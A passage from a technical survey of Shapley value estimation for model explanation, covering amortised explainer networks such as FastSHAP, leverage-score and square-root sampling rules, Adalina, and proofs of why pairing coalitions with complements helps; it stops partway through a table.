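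Later software has adopted the rule with small changes. The package described in *shapr* (2025) computes conditional Shapley values, adding coalitions in rounds and estimating the standard deviations by bootstrap. When it explains many predictions, it applies the threshold to the median across them, so up to half may still be above the threshold when sampling stops. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) uses a similar rule for an iterative estimator.

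### Games with random values

So far, v(S) has been a fixed number, but for some purposes it is an average over a whole data set, which takes a long time to compute even for one coalition. SAGE, for example, measures how much each feature improves a model's predictions overall. Its v(S) is the negative of the model's average loss when the model is given only the features in S. Shapley Effects, another measure of global importance, divides the variance of a model's output among its features.

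Covert and Lee treat such a game as random. V(S, u) is the value of coalition S for one randomly chosen row u, and v(S) is its average over rows. The Shapley values of the average game equal the average of the separate rows' Shapley values, as with marginal Shapley values. Computing either average over every row would take too long, so their method draws a coalition and a row together, evaluates V(S, u) once, and uses the result in place of v(S) in the estimate of b. Only the empty and grand coalitions require an average over the full data set. Both estimators remain consistent, and the unbiased one remains unbiased.

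Evaluating a coalition on one random row is noisier than averaging over all rows, but with 10,000 rows it takes about one ten-thousandth of the work. Covert and Lee tested the method with SAGE on the breast cancer data and Shapley Effects on the bank data. Estimators that averaged over all rows for every coalition were too slow to run to convergence. Within the number of samples shown, only the random-row estimators with pairing converged on both data sets.

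In one of these tests, SAGE with pairing, the unbiased version was slightly faster than KernelSHAP, which usually has the advantage. A likely reason is that differences between rows are part of the regression residual, so estimating A from the sample cannot cancel them. When most of the noise comes from the rows, the two estimators have similar errors.

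## Training a network to predict Shapley values, 2021 onwards

A sampling estimator starts over for each prediction it explains. To explain thousands of predictions by the same model, one can instead train a second neural network, called an explainer, that takes an input and returns estimates of its Shapley values. Training requires many evaluations of v, but each explanation then takes a single run of the explainer. Researchers call this amortisation because it spreads the computation needed for training over many explanations.

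Amortisation is possible because the Shapley values are a function of the input. For the model 6x₁ + 6x₁x₂ + 6x₂x₃ with an all-zeros baseline, this function is

φ₁ = 6x₁ + 3x₁x₂, φ₂ = 3x₁x₂ + 3x₂x₃, φ₃ = 3x₂x₃

which gives (9, 6, 3) for the input (1, 1, 1). For a real model nobody knows the function, but similar inputs often have similar Shapley values, so what the explainer learns from one input helps with others.

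### Training without exact values

One could compute exact Shapley values for many inputs and fit a network to them, but that requires the computation one is trying to avoid. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train the explainer directly on the least-squares objective that the Shapley values minimise. Their loss is the average, over inputs and random coalitions, of

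( v(S) − v(none) − φ̂(S) )²

where φ̂(S) is the sum of the credits that the explainer gives to the members of S. The Shapley kernel sets the probability of drawing each coalition. By the 1988 theorem, an explainer that minimises this loss for every input, with credits that have the correct total, returns exact Shapley values, even though its training data contain none.

To give the credits the correct total, FastSHAP adds an equal share of the missing amount to each player's credit. If the explainer returns (8, 7, 1.5) for the running game, the sum is 1.5 short of 18. Each player therefore gets another 0.5, which gives (8.5, 7.5, 2). The adjusted credits are the nearest point with the correct total, and the adjustment never increases the squared error, which here falls from 4.25 to 3.5.

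Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the training data.
2. Run the explainer on each input and adjust its credits to the correct total.
3. Draw several coalitions for each input, together with their complements. Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 coalitions per input for tabular data.
4. Evaluate v for these coalitions and average the squared errors.
5. Change the explainer's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces this average. Repeat until the loss on separate validation inputs stops improving.

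Adjusting the credits during training as well as prediction made the explainer more accurate on census data. Its average distance from the true values was 0.023 with the adjustment in both, 0.041 with the adjustment only in prediction, and 0.050 without it.

### A model for partial inputs

Step 4 would be slow if each evaluation of v meant averaging over many background rows. By default, FastSHAP therefore uses a separate model that accepts partial inputs. A special mask value replaces each absent feature, and the masked model learns to match the original model's prediction for the complete input. Because it does not receive the absent features, its best possible output is the conditional value function, which it computes in one run. (Jethani and colleagues call this model a surrogate, but it serves all inputs, unlike the surrogates that other estimators fit to a single value function.)

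Any error in the masked model carries over to v, and training the explainer for longer does not remove it. An explainer can also be trained without a masked model. Jethani and colleagues did this on bank marketing data for baseline and marginal values, with similar accuracy.

### FastSHAP's accuracy

The main accuracy test used three tabular data sets, with 12 features (census), 60 (news articles) and 96 (company bankruptcies). The reference values came from running KernelSHAP until it converged. Sampling estimators needed the following numbers of evaluations per prediction to match FastSHAP:

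| Estimator | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, reversed pairs | 200–500 |

The explainer was about as accurate as a good sampling method with a few hundred evaluations. It needs much less computation per prediction, but its estimates are not highly precise. With 12 features, 4,096 evaluations give the exact answer.

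For image classifiers, Jethani and colleagues divided each image into 196 regions. They had no true Shapley values for comparison, so they removed the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly classification accuracy fell. On the CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy during removal was 0.42 for FastSHAP and 0.54 for KernelSHAP with the same value function, where lower is better. When they added the top-ranked regions to an empty image, KernelSHAP did better, with 0.86 against 0.78. These tests check whether a method finds influential regions, but they do not measure its error in φ. KernelSHAP also ran with the library's default settings, which allow only 2,440 evaluations for 196 players.

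*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) compared a trained explainer with KernelSHAP more directly. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, here also 196, and can ignore missing patches by giving them no weight in its attention layers. This worked well only after further training with random patches missing. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model evaluations per image to match the explainer's accuracy.

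They also proved that the explainer's average distance from the true Shapley values is at most

√( 2Hₙ₋₁ × (L − L\*) )

where L is the explainer's loss, L\* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and Hₙ₋₁ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). Reducing the loss therefore tightens a limit on the error. But L\* is usually unknown, and it is not zero, because even the exact values do not fit v perfectly. In the running game L\* is 18, so a loss of 20 corresponds to a squared error of 3 × 2 = 6. An analyst who knows only that the loss is 20 cannot calculate this.

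### Learning from noisy estimates

A simpler way to train an explainer is ordinary regression on noisy Shapley value estimates that take little compute. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that this works if the estimates are unbiased. The average squared distance between the explainer's output and the estimates then equals the explainer's squared error plus the variance of the estimates. That variance does not depend on the explainer, so minimising the total also minimises the error.

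For player 1 in the running game, the best fit to labels from single random orderings is the average of those labels, which is the correct value, 9. If the labels always came from the order 1, 2, 3, the explainer would learn 6 instead.

An experiment on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, confirmed that bias does more harm than variance. Covert and colleagues compared labels from KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and SGD-Shapley, which solves the least-squares problem by gradient descent. SGD-Shapley's labels often had the smallest squared error, but they produced a poor explainer because their errors were partly systematic. KernelSHAP's labels had very small measured bias and, as expected, worked well. The explainers trained on them were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 evaluations per image, although the labels used roughly a tenth as many. With equal computation,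 the method and FastSHAP had similar accuracy.

The same approach works for data valuation. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Covert and colleagues used only five sampled marginal contributions per image. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the reference values, compared with 0.58 for the raw estimates. Unlike Ghorbani and Zou, they did not stop orderings early, because that would have biased the estimates used as training labels.

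### Text classifiers and other uses

In a text, the players are words or parts of words, so their number varies from text to text. A language model already computes a vector for each player, and in 2023 Chenghao Yang and co-authors published a method that turns each vector into a credit with a single linear layer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an explainer of this kind, built on the language model BERT and trained on estimates from 25 random orderings per text. It explains the label a classifier assigns to a text, which is easier than explaining text that a language model generates.

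Work from 2025 and 2026 extends amortisation to other settings:

- *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains explainers with the least-squares loss to credit the features of a situation for an agent's choice of action or its expected reward.
- Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, train one network whose credits add up to its own prediction. They report significantly more accurate explanations than FastSHAP's on tabular data and images. But the network replaces the model, so the method does not help someone who has to explain an existing one.
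- *OperatorSHAP* (2026) covers neural operators, networks that map one function to another, such as the initial state of a physical system to a later state. It trains a single explainer on Shapley values from grids of several resolutions.

### How many inputs justify the training

Training an explainer network saves time overall if the network is then used to explain enough inputs. In the FastSHAP experiments, KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The FastSHAP explainer took 694 minutes to train and 0.04 minutes to explain 1,000 images, so the break-even point is about 1,530 images. On Imagenette, KernelSHAP took 1,090 minutes and training took 146 minutes, so the break-even point is about 135 images.

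Both figures depend on how many evaluations the alternative uses. If a better sampling method needed only a fifth as many, the break-even point would be five times as high. It is fairer to compare methods at equal accuracy, which the vision-transformer work allows. Its training made 100 passes through the data with 32 coalitions per image, or 3,200 evaluations for each image. With Imagenette's 9,469 training images, that is about 30 million evaluations, and KernelSHAP would use as many to explain some 250 images at 120,000 each. (This leaves out the time for training the masked model and for updating the explainer, and assumes that the figure of 120,000 applies to Imagenette.)

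The 2024 experiments suggest a similar number. Covert and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 2,440 evaluations per image. For the amortised method, they used 2,257 evaluations per image to produce labels and the rest of the computation for training. Amortisation had the lower error at every data set size tested, from 250 to 10,000 images. In data valuation with tabular data, however, the gain was small for 250 examples and grew with the size of the data set.

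An explainer is also specific to one model, so if the model changes every week, only that week's explanations count towards the break-even point. For tree ensembles, exact algorithms for path-dependent and marginal values are usually fast enough to make an explainer unnecessary.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The proof that an ideal explainer returns exact Shapley values covers only inputs from the explainer's training distribution. In the reinforcement-learning version, the proof covers only situations that the agent's policy can reach.

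If every training input for the running model has x₂ = 1, the formulas φ̂ = (9x₁, 3x₁ + 3x₃, 3x₃) are correct for all of the training data, and an explainer could learn them. For the new input (1, 0, 1), the model's output is 6 and the true Shapley values are (6, 0, 0), but this explainer returns (9, 6, 3). FastSHAP adjusts these values to (5, 2, −1), which correctly sum to 6 but are still individually wrong.

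Covert and colleagues found in 2024 that explainers also work well on images they were not trained on, but those images came from the same data set as the training images. This is no evidence that explainers work on data from a new source, such as a new camera or a new kind of customer. The gap is serious because unusual inputs are often the ones people want explained.

### Correcting a prediction with fresh samples

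An explainer returns the same credits every time it runs on a given input, so more computation at prediction time does not reduce its error, as it would for a consistent sampling estimator. A larger network or more training might reduce the error, but the user cannot tell from a single output whether either is needed.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) propose a remedy in *Selective Explanations*. They first identify inputs for which the explainer is probably inaccurate, either by training several explainers and measuring how much they disagree, or by training another network to predict the error. In a test on Toxigen, a data set of toxic and harmless texts, the explainer's mean squared error was 0.032 overall but less than 0.007 for the half of the texts whose explanations seemed most reliable.

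For the other inputs, they draw a fresh sample and combine the two estimates:

λ × explainer's estimate + (1 − λ) × fresh estimate

They choose λ on separate calibration data, with a different value for each level of predicted error. If the explainer's squared error is B and the fresh estimate is unbiased with variance V, the best weight is λ = V/(B + V). The combination then has a mean squared error of BV/(B + V), which is lower than both B and V. For the credits (8.5, 7.5, 2) in the running game, B is 3.5. An estimate from four random orderings has a total variance of 10.5 over the three players, so the best λ is 0.75 and the mean squared error falls to 2.625.

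On two of the four data sets, the fresh estimates alone were less accurate than the explainer's, but combining the two still reduced the error. In one example, a classifier had labelled a restaurant review as negative. The explainer missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than". Combining its estimate with a fresh one reduced the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

The fresh sample can be large. It was 32 evaluations for the tabular data, but for text it was 12 random orderings, or about 1,200 evaluations for a 100-word text. The weight λ also has to fall as the sample grows. If λ stayed at 0.75 in the running game, the squared error would never fall below 0.75² × 3.5, or about 2, even with unlimited fresh samples.

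## Choosing which coalitions to sample, 2024 to 2026

KernelSHAP draws each coalition with a probability proportional to its Shapley kernel weight, so every draw counts equally in the regression. Other sampling distributions also give consistent estimates if the regression divides each coalition's kernel weight by its probability of being drawn, but the accuracy for a given budget m depends on the distribution. Musco and Witter regard KernelSHAP's distribution as a heuristic, and in 2024 they proposed LeverageSHAP, which uses a distribution based on leverage scores instead.

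### Leverage scores

A row's leverage score in a regression is how much its fitted value rises when its observed value rises by 1. A score near 0 means the other rows largely determine the fitted value. If the score is near 1, no other row supplies the same information, so a sample should be likely to include that row.

The usual theory covers regressions without constraints, so Musco and Witter first remove the efficiency constraint. They give each player an equal share Δ/n and fit only the deviations from it, which must sum to zero. Subtracting the average from any n numbers makes them sum to zero, so the regression can fit n unconstrained numbers and include this subtraction in the model. The subtraction is a projection that turns the row of ones and zeros for a coalition of size s into a row with 1 − s/n for each member and −s/n for everyone else. The squares of these entries add up to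 s(n − s)/n.

The leverage score compares this with the total over all rows. By the proof of the 1988 theorem, the weighted squares of all rows add up to 1/n in every direction that keeps the sum of the credits fixed. The score of a coalition of size s is therefore

n × w(s) × s(n − s)/n = w(s) × s(n − s) = 1/C(n, s)

In the running game, every intermediate coalition has a score of 1/3. Raising v(1) by 1, for example, raises φ₁ by 1/3.

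For each size, the coalitions' scores add up to 1. One can therefore sample coalitions in proportion to their scores by drawing a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size, without listing all 2ⁿ − 2 scores.

A third rule lies between this one and KernelSHAP's. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, draw size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). With ten players, the probabilities are:

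| Rule | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.196 | 0.110 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| Square root (Adalina) | 0.151 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Sizes 6 to 9 mirror sizes 4 to 1. The rules differ more in larger games. With 100 players, KernelSHAP takes 20 per cent of its draws from coalitions of size 1 or 99, the square-root rule 7 per cent and LeverageSHAP 2 per cent. The three rules are identical for the running game, which has only two intermediate sizes.

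### What a given budget guarantees

Musco and Witter's main theorem says that a budget proportional to

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

is enough for LeverageSHAP to bring the regression objective within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed δ this is about n log n + n/ε.

The two terms correspond to two ways a sample can make the regression inaccurate. One is that the sample may contain too little information about some combination of credits, like the earlier sample of {3} and {1, 2}, which could not separate players 1 and 2. With about n log n draws, the sampled rows represent every combination to within a factor of two.

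The second term concerns the residuals, the parts of v that the best additive function misses. Over all coalitions, the weighted residuals cancel and do not affect the credits. In a sample they cancel only approximately, and the remainder shows up in the regression as a difference between players. The remainder's average squared size is proportional to n/m. The proof uses Markov's inequality to turn a bound on the average into a bound on the probability of a large error, which is why δ appears in the denominator. Reducing the probability of failure from 10 to 1 per cent multiplies this term by ten.

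The growth in n is close to the best possible for this kind of regression, because even the most elaborate sampling schemes need about n/ε observations in the worst case. But the theorem does not specify the constants, so an analyst cannot use it to choose m.

### From a good fit to accurate Shapley values

A nearly optimal fit can still give inaccurate Shapley values. The squared error in φ is n times the excess of the objective over its minimum, and the theorem allows an excess of ε times that minimum. In the running game, the minimum is 18, so with ε = 0.1 the objective can reach 19.8 and the squared error can reach 3 × 1.8 = 5.4. The estimate (10.6, 4.4, 3) would meet the guarantee, although it overstates the gap between players 1 and 2 by a factor of two. For an additive game with the same Shapley values, the minimum is zero, so the same guarantee requires the exact answer.

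Musco and Witter express this in a corollary:

squared error ≤ ε × γ × (sum of the squared Shapley values)

Here γ is the part of v that the additive fit misses divided by the part it captures, after removing the equal split. In the running game γ is 18/6 = 3, so the bound is 0.1 × 3 × 126 = 37.8. This is much looser than 5.4 because the corollary uses the squared length of φ instead of its squared distance from the equal split.

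To test whether the dependence on γ is real, they also constructed games of 10 to 16 players with chosen values of γ. The relative error in φ rose with γ for LeverageSHAP and both versions of KernelSHAP, while the relative excess of the objective stayed flat. The models trained on the four smallest data sets mostly had a low γ, but computing γ takes all 2ⁿ evaluations, so users of large models do not know its value.

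### Which rule suits which game

Liu and colleagues give a formula for the main part of an estimator's error, and show that it is already a good approximation when m is n times some power of log n. For a regression that samples size s with probability q(s), it reduces to

mean squared error ≈ (n/m) × Σ r²(s) / ( q(s) × s(n − s) )

where r²(s) is the average squared residual among coalitions of size s. In the running game, r² is 18 for both sizes and q is 1/2, which gives 108/m, as before.

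The error is smallest when q(s) is proportional to the square root of r²(s)/(s(n − s)). Each of the three rules is therefore the best choice for a different kind of residual:

- KernelSHAP's rule, if the squared residuals are largest for very small and very large coalitions, in proportion to 1/(s(n − s)).
- The square-root rule, if they are the same for all sizes.
- LeverageSHAP's rule, if they are largest for medium-sized coalitions, in proportion to s(n − s).

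Interactions between two players produce the last pattern. The additive fit gives each player half of the interaction, so it is off by half the interaction for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two players, and exact for all others. The share of coalitions of size s that contain exactly one of two given players is proportional to s(n − s). If there are many interactions with unrelated signs, the average squared residual is also proportional to s(n − s).

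For such games, the formula predicts that LeverageSHAP's error will be 0.62 times KernelSHAP's with 60 players and 0.57 times with 100. In Musco and Witter's results, the ratio was similar, between 0.57 and 0.65 on the four largest data sets, with a budget of 10n and when neither method paired coalitions with their complements.

When the evaluations of v contain random noise, the residuals can be equal at all sizes, and the formula then gives KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP the same error. In Musco and Witter's experiments with noise added to v, LeverageSHAP had the lowest error of the main methods when the noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, LeverageSHAP and the SHAP library's KernelSHAP had similar error, and the library's was slightly lower in some cases.

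Since the residuals are unknown in advance, EASE, an estimator proposed by Liu and colleagues, learns the sampling distribution from a pilot sample. It uses part of the evaluation budget to estimate where the residuals are large, then draws the remaining coalitions accordingly. Liu and colleagues report lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations.

### A guarantee for KernelSHAP

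KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee for a finite budget when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) provided one, and its analysis also covers unbiased KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP.

The leverage scores suggest why KernelSHAP should have one. It draws medium-sized coalitions less often than their scores require, by a factor of at most 1.6 with 10 players, 2.6 with 100 and 3.7 with 1,000. Increasing the sampling budget by the same factor makes up for the shortfall. Because the factor grows only with the logarithm of n, KernelSHAP's rule is somewhat wasteful in large games but does not fail.

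Chen and colleagues also proposed using the geometric mean of the KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP distributions, which is the square-root rule. Li and colleagues later proved that this rule, and no other, minimises their bound for unbiased KernelSHAP when v is bounded. If no coalition's value exceeds C in absolute terms, the number of evaluations that keeps the straight-line distance between the estimate and φ below ε, with probability 1 − δ, is at most

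4 n D C² ln(2/δ) / ε²

where D is the sum of 1/(q(s) × s(n − s)) over all sizes. Under the square-root rule, D is always below π², or about 9.9. Under the other two rules, D grows like 2 ln n. They need 4 per cent more evaluations with 10 players, 26 per cent more with 100 and 61 per cent more with 1,000.

This bound has explicit constants and does not require v to be nearly additive. Suppose v is a predicted probability and there are 100 players. Subtracting 1/2 from every value leaves φ unchanged and makes C = 1/2. Getting within a distance of 0.1 of φ, a typical error of 0.01 per player, then takes about 300,000 evaluations for 95 per cent confidence. That is a worst case, and most games need far fewer.

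The square-root rule's advantage depends on the bound C. Chen and colleagues constructed a game in which the rule does worse than leverage sampling by a factor of √n, but the values in that game grow in proportion to n.

### Adalina

Adalina modifies unbiased KernelSHAP, reducing its variance by subtracting the average value of the sampled coalitions. For the Shapley value, it works as follows:

1. Draw a size by the square-root rule, then a random coalition S of that size, and evaluate v(S).
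2. Give each member of S a multiplier of 1/(q(s) × s) and every other player −1/(q(s) × (n − s)).
3. Update three running averages: the multipliers, the multipliers times v(S), and v(S) itself.
4. At the end, subtract the average of v(S) times the average multipliers from the average products, and add Δ/n to each player's result.

The earlier sample of {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2} has an average value of 4.5, and Adalina returns (10.9, 6.4, 0.75). Its squared error is 8.7, compared with 31.5 for unbiased KernelSHAP and 9.36 for KernelSHAP.

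Li and colleagues prove that estimating the average from the same sample adds only a term of order 1/m² to the mean squared error. They also show that one can subtract any function of coalition size without biasing the estimate, because the multipliers average to zero within each size. The choice of function makes a large difference in the running game:

| Subtracted from v(S) | Mean squared error |
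|---|---|
| Nothing | 234/m |
| An equal share Δ/n per member, or 6s | 126/m |
| The average over all intermediate coalitions, 5 | 84/m |
| The average for size s, which is 2 or 8 | 30/m |

The third row is Adalina with the average known exactly. Li and colleagues do not test the last option but suggest exploring this property in future work.

The ranking of methods can change in other games. In tests on trees trained on 12 data sets with 32 to 3,072 features, Adalina performed consistently well for related measures such as the Banzhaf value. For the Shapley value, however, a version of unbiased KernelSHAP that subtracts a multiple of s was sometimes significantly better. A likely reason is that v often rises steadily with the number of features present, and subtracting a constant does not remove that trend.

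Adalina was compared only with methods whose memory use grows in proportion to n, the number of players. This excludes KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP, because a regression normally stores an n × n matrix. That matrix is small by current standards for 3,072 features but takes 20 gigabytes when the players are 50,000 training examples, so Adalina's low memory use matters mainly for data valuation.

### Sampling without replacement

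Evaluating v on the same coalition twice gives no new information. LeverageSHAP therefore makes one random choice for each pair of complementary coalitions, including both or neither. The probability of including a pair is proportional to the leverage score, capped at 1, and scaled so that the expected number of evaluations equals m.

With 10 players and a budget of 100, two evaluations go to the empty and grand coalitions. All 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 reach the cap, so the sample always includes them. The other 78 evaluations are divided equally among sizes 2 to 8, about 11 for each. With the same budget, the SHAP library makes about 15 of its 80 random draws from size 2 and 9 from size 5.

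Sampling without replacement makes the estimate exact as m approaches 2ⁿ, whereas sampling with replacement still misses some coalitions. In Musco and Witter's tests on small data sets, sampling without replacement typically halved the error, and the gain grew as m approached 2ⁿ. It had little effect with many players, because random draws then rarely repeat a coalition.

The program they released differs slightly from the algorithm in the theorem. It fixes the number of coalitions of each size at the expected number, rounded, instead of leaving it to chance. Their proof relies on independent decisions, so it does not strictly cover this version, although they believe the guarantee still holds. A version that left the number of coalitions of each size to chance was about equally accurate.

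### Results on eight data sets

Musco and Witter compared LeverageSHAP with the SHAP library's KernelSHAP on boosted trees for eight data sets, using budgets from 5n to 160n and 100 runs for each. When the budget was below 2ⁿ, LeverageSHAP's mean squared error was on average half the library's.

This average combines errors of about 25 per cent of the library's on the three data sets with 8 to 12 features and about 65 per cent on the four larger ones, where sampling is most necessary. The eighth data set had only four features, so both methods were exact. Squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, so the result for the larger data sets is equivalent to using about a third fewer evaluations.

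Much of the advantage on the three small data sets probably arises because the library leaves half-size coalitions unpaired, which affects all three since each has an even number of features. On the California housing data, with 8 features and a budget of 80, a simple KernelSHAP that paired every coalition had less than a quarter of the library's error, even though it sampled with replacement.

A fairer test of leverage scores changes only the sampling distribution. When both estimators used pairing and sampled with replacement, at a budget of 10n, leverage sampling reduced the mean error by 38 to 47 per cent on the four larger data sets and by 4 to 25 per cent on the three small ones. Pairing has a larger effect than either change, reducing LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of about four or more.

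### Replacing random weights with fixed ones

An estimator can also keep KernelSHAP's sampling distribution and improve the weights. When KernelSHAP samples with replacement, it weights each distinct coalition by the number of times that coalition was drawn, which depends partly on chance.

Suppose seven draws from the running game return {1} twice and the other five intermediate coalitions once each. All the values of v are now known, but a regression that counts {1} twice gives (8.25, 6.375, 3.375). Weighting the six coalitions equally gives the correct Shapley values, (9, 6, 3).

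Olsen and Jullum replace the actual count with its expected value, given that the coalition appears at least once. If a coalition has probability p per draw and there are L draws, its weight is

L p / ( 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ )

With 10 players and 100 draws, this gives 2.28 for a coalition of size 1 and 1.01 for a coalition of size 5, regardless of how many times each was actually drawn.

The denominator is the probability that the coalition enters the sample at all, so the weight is, up to a constant, the kernel weight divided by the inclusion probability. LeverageSHAP weights its coalitions by the same rule, which its paper derives by a different argument.

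Olsen and Jullum's best version combines these weights with the library's practice of including some sizes completely, and pairs every randomly drawn coalition. They tested it on simulated data with 10 and 20 features and on wine-quality data with 11 features, using conditional value functions. For equal accuracy, it needed fewer distinct coalitions than each of the existing methods:

| Compared with | Reduction in coalitions |
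|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 50–95% |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 25–50% |
| The SHAP library's version | 5–50% |

Some of the improvement over the library comes from consistent pairing. The wine data have an odd number of features, so the library already pairs every coalition it draws, and the improvement there comes from the weights.

The savings depend on the budget and on how strongly the features are correlated. Accuracy also improves abruptly when the budget becomes large enough to include every coalition of another pair of sizes. With 10 features, this happens at 268 coalitions, when sizes 2 and 8 are fully included along with sizes 1 and 9, so a budget slightly above 268 gives much more accurate estimates than one slightly below.

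These games are small enough to compute every coalition's value. Repeated draws are most common in small games, so the saving may be smaller with hundreds of features. Olsen and Jullum neither prove that their weights are optimal nor give an error bound.

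## Why pairing a coalition with its complement helps, 2021 to 2026

When Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling in 2021, they measured an average ninefold speedup for KernelSHAP but could only partly explain it. Later estimators, including LeverageSHAP, adopted pairing because it worked in experiments. Proofs from 2025 and 2026 show that pairing helps because it cancels a part of the value function v that does not affect the Shapley values but adds error to the regression estimates.

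### The 2021 theorem

Covert and Lee's theorem concerns unbiased KernelSHAP, which uses the exact matrix A and estimates only the vector b. Let z again be the column of zeros and ones that represents a coalition S. A draw of S contributes v(S) z to the estimate of b, and the complement contributes v(complement) × (1 − z). The theorem compares pairs with the same number of independently drawn coalitions. The reduction in the covariance of b is proportional to

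G = −Cov( v(S) z, v(complement) (1 − z) )

If G is positive semidefinite, meaning that aᵀGa is nonnegative for every column of numbers a, pairing does not increase the variance of any credit or weighted sum of credits.

Many games do not meet this condition. For the running game,

G = [16 6 2; 6 9 6; 2 6 4]

which has a determinant of −36, and a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative determinant. Pairing reduces the variance of all three credits anyway, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

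Covert and Lee also proved that the diagonal entries of G are never negative for any game. They concluded that pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley estimate, but this does not follow, because the diagonal of G determines how pairing changes the variance of each entry of b, while a Shapley estimate depends on the differences between entries. Subtracting 5 from every value in the running game, including v(none), gives a counterexample. The Shapley values stay the same, and pairing still lowers the variance of every entry of b (for player 1, from 6.25/m to 4/m), but it raises the variance of every Shapley estimate. The table shows these variances multiplied by the budget m.

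| Values and sampling | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values, single coalitions | 69 | 60 | 105 |
| 5 subtracted, single coalitions | 9 | 30 | 45 |
| Either version, pairs | 12 | 48 | 84 |

Both versions give identical paired estimates because a constant cancels between a coalition and its complement. In this game, subtracting a good constant helps the unbiased estimator more than pairing does. Covert and Lee had no comparable theorem for KernelSHAP itself.

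### Exact answers when only pairs of players interact

Mayer and Wüthrich explained the gain for one class of games in 2025. Let T be the complement of S. The constraint makes x(T) equal to Δ − x(S), so the two squared errors of a pair depend on the same unknown, x(S). Their sum is smallest when

x(S) = ( Δ + v(S) − v(T) ) / 2

Each pair therefore gives the regression one target for x(S) instead of two.

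Suppose v has no interactions among more than two players, and players i and j have an interaction worth w. If both are in S, the interaction adds w to Δ and to v(S), so it adds w to the target. If only one is in S, it adds w to Δ alone, so the target rises by w/2. If neither is in S, it adds w to both Δ and v(T), and these cancel. The target therefore includes half of the interaction for each of i and j that is in S, which matches how the Shapley value divides it. The true φ satisfies every such equation, so any paired sample that determines the credits returns φ with no error.

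In the running game, two pairs are enough. The coalitions {1} and {2, 3} are both worth 6, while {2} is worth 0 and {1, 3} is worth 6. This gives

φ₁ − φ₂ − φ₃ = 0

φ₂ − φ₁ − φ₃ = −6

These equations and the total of 18 from the empty and grand coalitions give exactly (9, 6, 3) from six of the eight evaluations. The method never evaluates v(3) or v(12), so it would still return (9, 6, 3) if v(12) were 15 instead of 12. That answer would be wrong because the change introduces a three-player interaction, and the Shapley values would be (9.5, 6.5, 2).

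For n players, n − 1 suitable pairs are enough. With 100 players, that means 198 coalitions plus the two end points, even though such a game can contain 4,950 interactions. The regression needs only half the sum of each player's interactions, so it doesn't have to estimate them separately. One suitable choice is to pair single players with the coalition of everyone else. The equation for player i then gives φᵢ as the average of i's marginal contributions to the empty coalition and to the coalition of all other players. For player 1 in the running game, these contributions are 6 and 12.

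Mayer and Wüthrich also proved a claim in the SHAP documentation that one ordering and its reverse give exact values for the same games. This method and paired KernelSHAP differ when only part of a game is this simple. In a five-player example, players 1 and 2 interacted only with each other, while the other three had more complicated interactions. One ordering and its reverse gave players 1 and 2 their exact values. Paired KernelSHAP with 100 random pairs gave player 1 a value of −0.859 instead of the exact −0.815, because the regression fits all players' values together, so errors from one group spread to the other.

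This does not make orderings better in general. In the same example, the single pair of orderings gave player 4 a value of 1.48 instead of the true 0.60. In a ten-player example, paired KernelSHAP was the more accurate method for a given number of evaluations.

### A second-degree fit without the extra terms

Trained models usually have some interactions among three or more players, so exactness in simpler games cannot fully explain why pairing helps. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved a result for every v that compares KernelSHAP with a regression that has an extra term for each pair of players. Each term counts only when both players are in the coalition. Splitting it equally between them gives the Shapley values of the fitted polynomial.

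They proved that KernelSHAP and the second-degree fit return identical credits if every sampled coalition comes with its complement and the sample determines the second-degree fit uniquely. Mayer and Wüthrich's result follows because a second-degree polynomial exactly reproduces a game with no interactions among more than two players. In other games, paired KernelSHAP has only the error that remains after fitting all the pairwise terms, although it never estimates those terms.

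For 100 players, paired KernelSHAP can have a unique solution with 198 coalitions. A second-degree fit to paired coalitions needs at least 9,900 coalitions, because each pair gives only one equation for the 4,950 pairwise terms.

In experiments with paired sampling, the third- and fourth-degree fits also coincided. Fumagalli and colleagues conjectured that the same holds for every odd degree and the next even one. Their proof does not settle the conjecture because it requires writing out both solutions explicitly, which becomes unwieldy for higher degrees.

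### The odd and even parts of a game

Fumagalli and colleagues proved the conjecture later that year in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, using a simpler argument. Any value function is the sum of two parts:

odd part of v(S) = ( v(S) − v(complement) ) / 2

even part of v(S) = ( v(S) + v(complement) ) / 2

The odd part changes sign when one replaces a coalition with its complement, and the even part stays the same. For the running game, the parts are:

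| Coalition and complement | v | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none and 123 | 0 and 18 | −9 and 9 | 9 |
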